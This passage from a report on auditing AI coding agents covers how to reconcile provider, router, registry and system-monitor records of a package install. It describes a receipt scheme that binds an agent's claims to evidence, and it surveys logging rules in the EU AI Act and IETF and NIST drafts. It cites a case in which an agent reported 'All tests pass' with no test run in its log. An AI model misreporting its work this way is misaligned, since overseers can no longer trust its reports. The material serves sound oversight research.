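**Changed package.** If the provider's record is genuine, the auditor can conclude that the package name changed after the model produced it. That contradicts the claim, and the model should not be blamed. The auditor cannot yet conclude that the router changed the name, because the client could have received lodash, run something else and logged a false response to match.

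The monitor's copy of the decrypted response can help locate the change. If that copy contains lodash, the change happened on the developer's machine. If it contains the other package, the change happened earlier, but with a chain of routers the auditor still can't tell which router was responsible. The provider might also have altered its own record to avoid blame. If the client received a signature with the response, the provider couldn't later change its account of what it sent.

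If the registry is honest and its key is safe, the auditor may conclude that someone used the agent's token to download a second package, and that the client's log doesn't record everything done with that token. This doesn't prove that the agent requested the package. The developer may have used the same token, a thief may have copied it, or npm may have fetched the package automatically while installing the project's other dependencies.

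The monitor's record has no separate command for the second package, but a monitor like AgentSight would miss a command that the developer typed in another window. The package's origin therefore can't be determined from this record. Zhao reaches the same conclusion about a similar case, in which a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contained three. A person might have used the account to send the fourth. In the build repair, the auditor should ask the registry's operator which machine downloaded the package and look for the package on the developer's disk.

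Even if all four records agree on lodash, they support the claim that nothing else was installed only if at least one of them would have captured any other installation. The registry's receipts don't cover packages from elsewhere, and the monitor may have been off for part of the session. A missing receipt from the registry shows that nothing was downloaded from it only if its records for that period are complete.

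### Claims that the record doesn't support

Users often read only an agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the agents' session logs. In one case an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a way to bind each claim in an agent's answer to the evidence for it. A citation and an action log can both be valid without belonging together. For example, someone could attach the output of last week's successful build to today's claim that the build works. Their receipt therefore combines four things:

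- the exact words of the claim and their position in the answer
- the source passage that the agent cites, with its position and hash
- the ordered sequence of actions up to the answer
- the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it

The system hashes these together, so in simplified form the receipt contains

*D* = *H*(actions, claim, position, sources, versions).

Changing or swapping any part changes *D*. A checking program rebuilds each part from the stored records and rejects the receipt if anything doesn't match.

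The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim to a different run or replacing a source with another version. The program detected 1,275 of them (99.6%) and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. Reliable detection depended on the combined hash. When the researchers moved claims between answers, a citation with a separate action log exposed 18.0% of the changes, adding a shared run number raised this to 22.7%, and the full receipt exposed 99.2%. Creating and checking a receipt took about 2 milliseconds, while repeating the whole run to confirm its result took about 17 seconds.

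An intact receipt can still point to evidence that doesn't support the claim. In another test, the program rejected all 144 receipts with structural damage, such as a wrong hash or reordered events. But it accepted all 16 receipts in which the claim shared words with the source without following from it. Its support rule required only that at least half the words in the claim appear in the source. The claim "the build succeeded after installing lodash" could therefore pass even if the source said "the build failed after installing lodash".

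Hu and colleagues therefore report intactness and support separately. On 384 claim-source pairs judged by people, the word-overlap rule accepted 32.3% of unsupported claims. A stricter rule that also looks for conflicts between claim and source accepted 7.3%, or 9.4% on previously unseen kinds of error. The stricter rule also found support for fewer of the claims that needed it, 44.8% compared with 57.8% for the word-overlap rule.

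The design assumes that the recording software records actions accurately. If a compromised client logged a build that never ran, detecting the false entry would still require the system-level record or a service's receipt.

### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether the duty applies to an agent depends on what it is used for, so an ordinary coding agent may fall outside it.

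| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Protection against alteration | Independent recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, not yet applicable | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from the IETF | Working-group draft | Required | Not required |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual draft | Public log recommended for important records | Recommended, with exceptions |
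| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Public drafts | Outside their subject | Outside their subject |

Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who must write them. Two technical standards may add detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao did not have access to either text, so it is unclear whether they require more than Article 12 does.

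The AIMS draft from September 2026 states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". It follows an earlier individual proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The tamper-evidence requirement applies to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty. The minimum record includes the requested action but not its arguments, so a protected log could comply with the draft without showing whether the agent installed lodash or another package. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion format that would help fill this gap, with one signed record covering the exact request that someone authorised and a second covering the request that the system recorded as sent.

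Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closest to requiring an independent party to write the records. They want services to record requests as they arrive, not as the agent reports them, and a separate auditing service to sign and store the records. But they allow one company to run both the agent and the recorder if it registers the records in a transparency log. The log would reveal later changes to the records but not entries the company never submitted. Their draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

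NIST's two drafts cover how to document models and datasets and how to evaluate AI systems. NIST also started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that the concept paper named five areas of work but gave no guidance on implementing them. Zhao proposes that future standards require each operator to name a second writer for every important type of action and to routinely compare the two writers' records.
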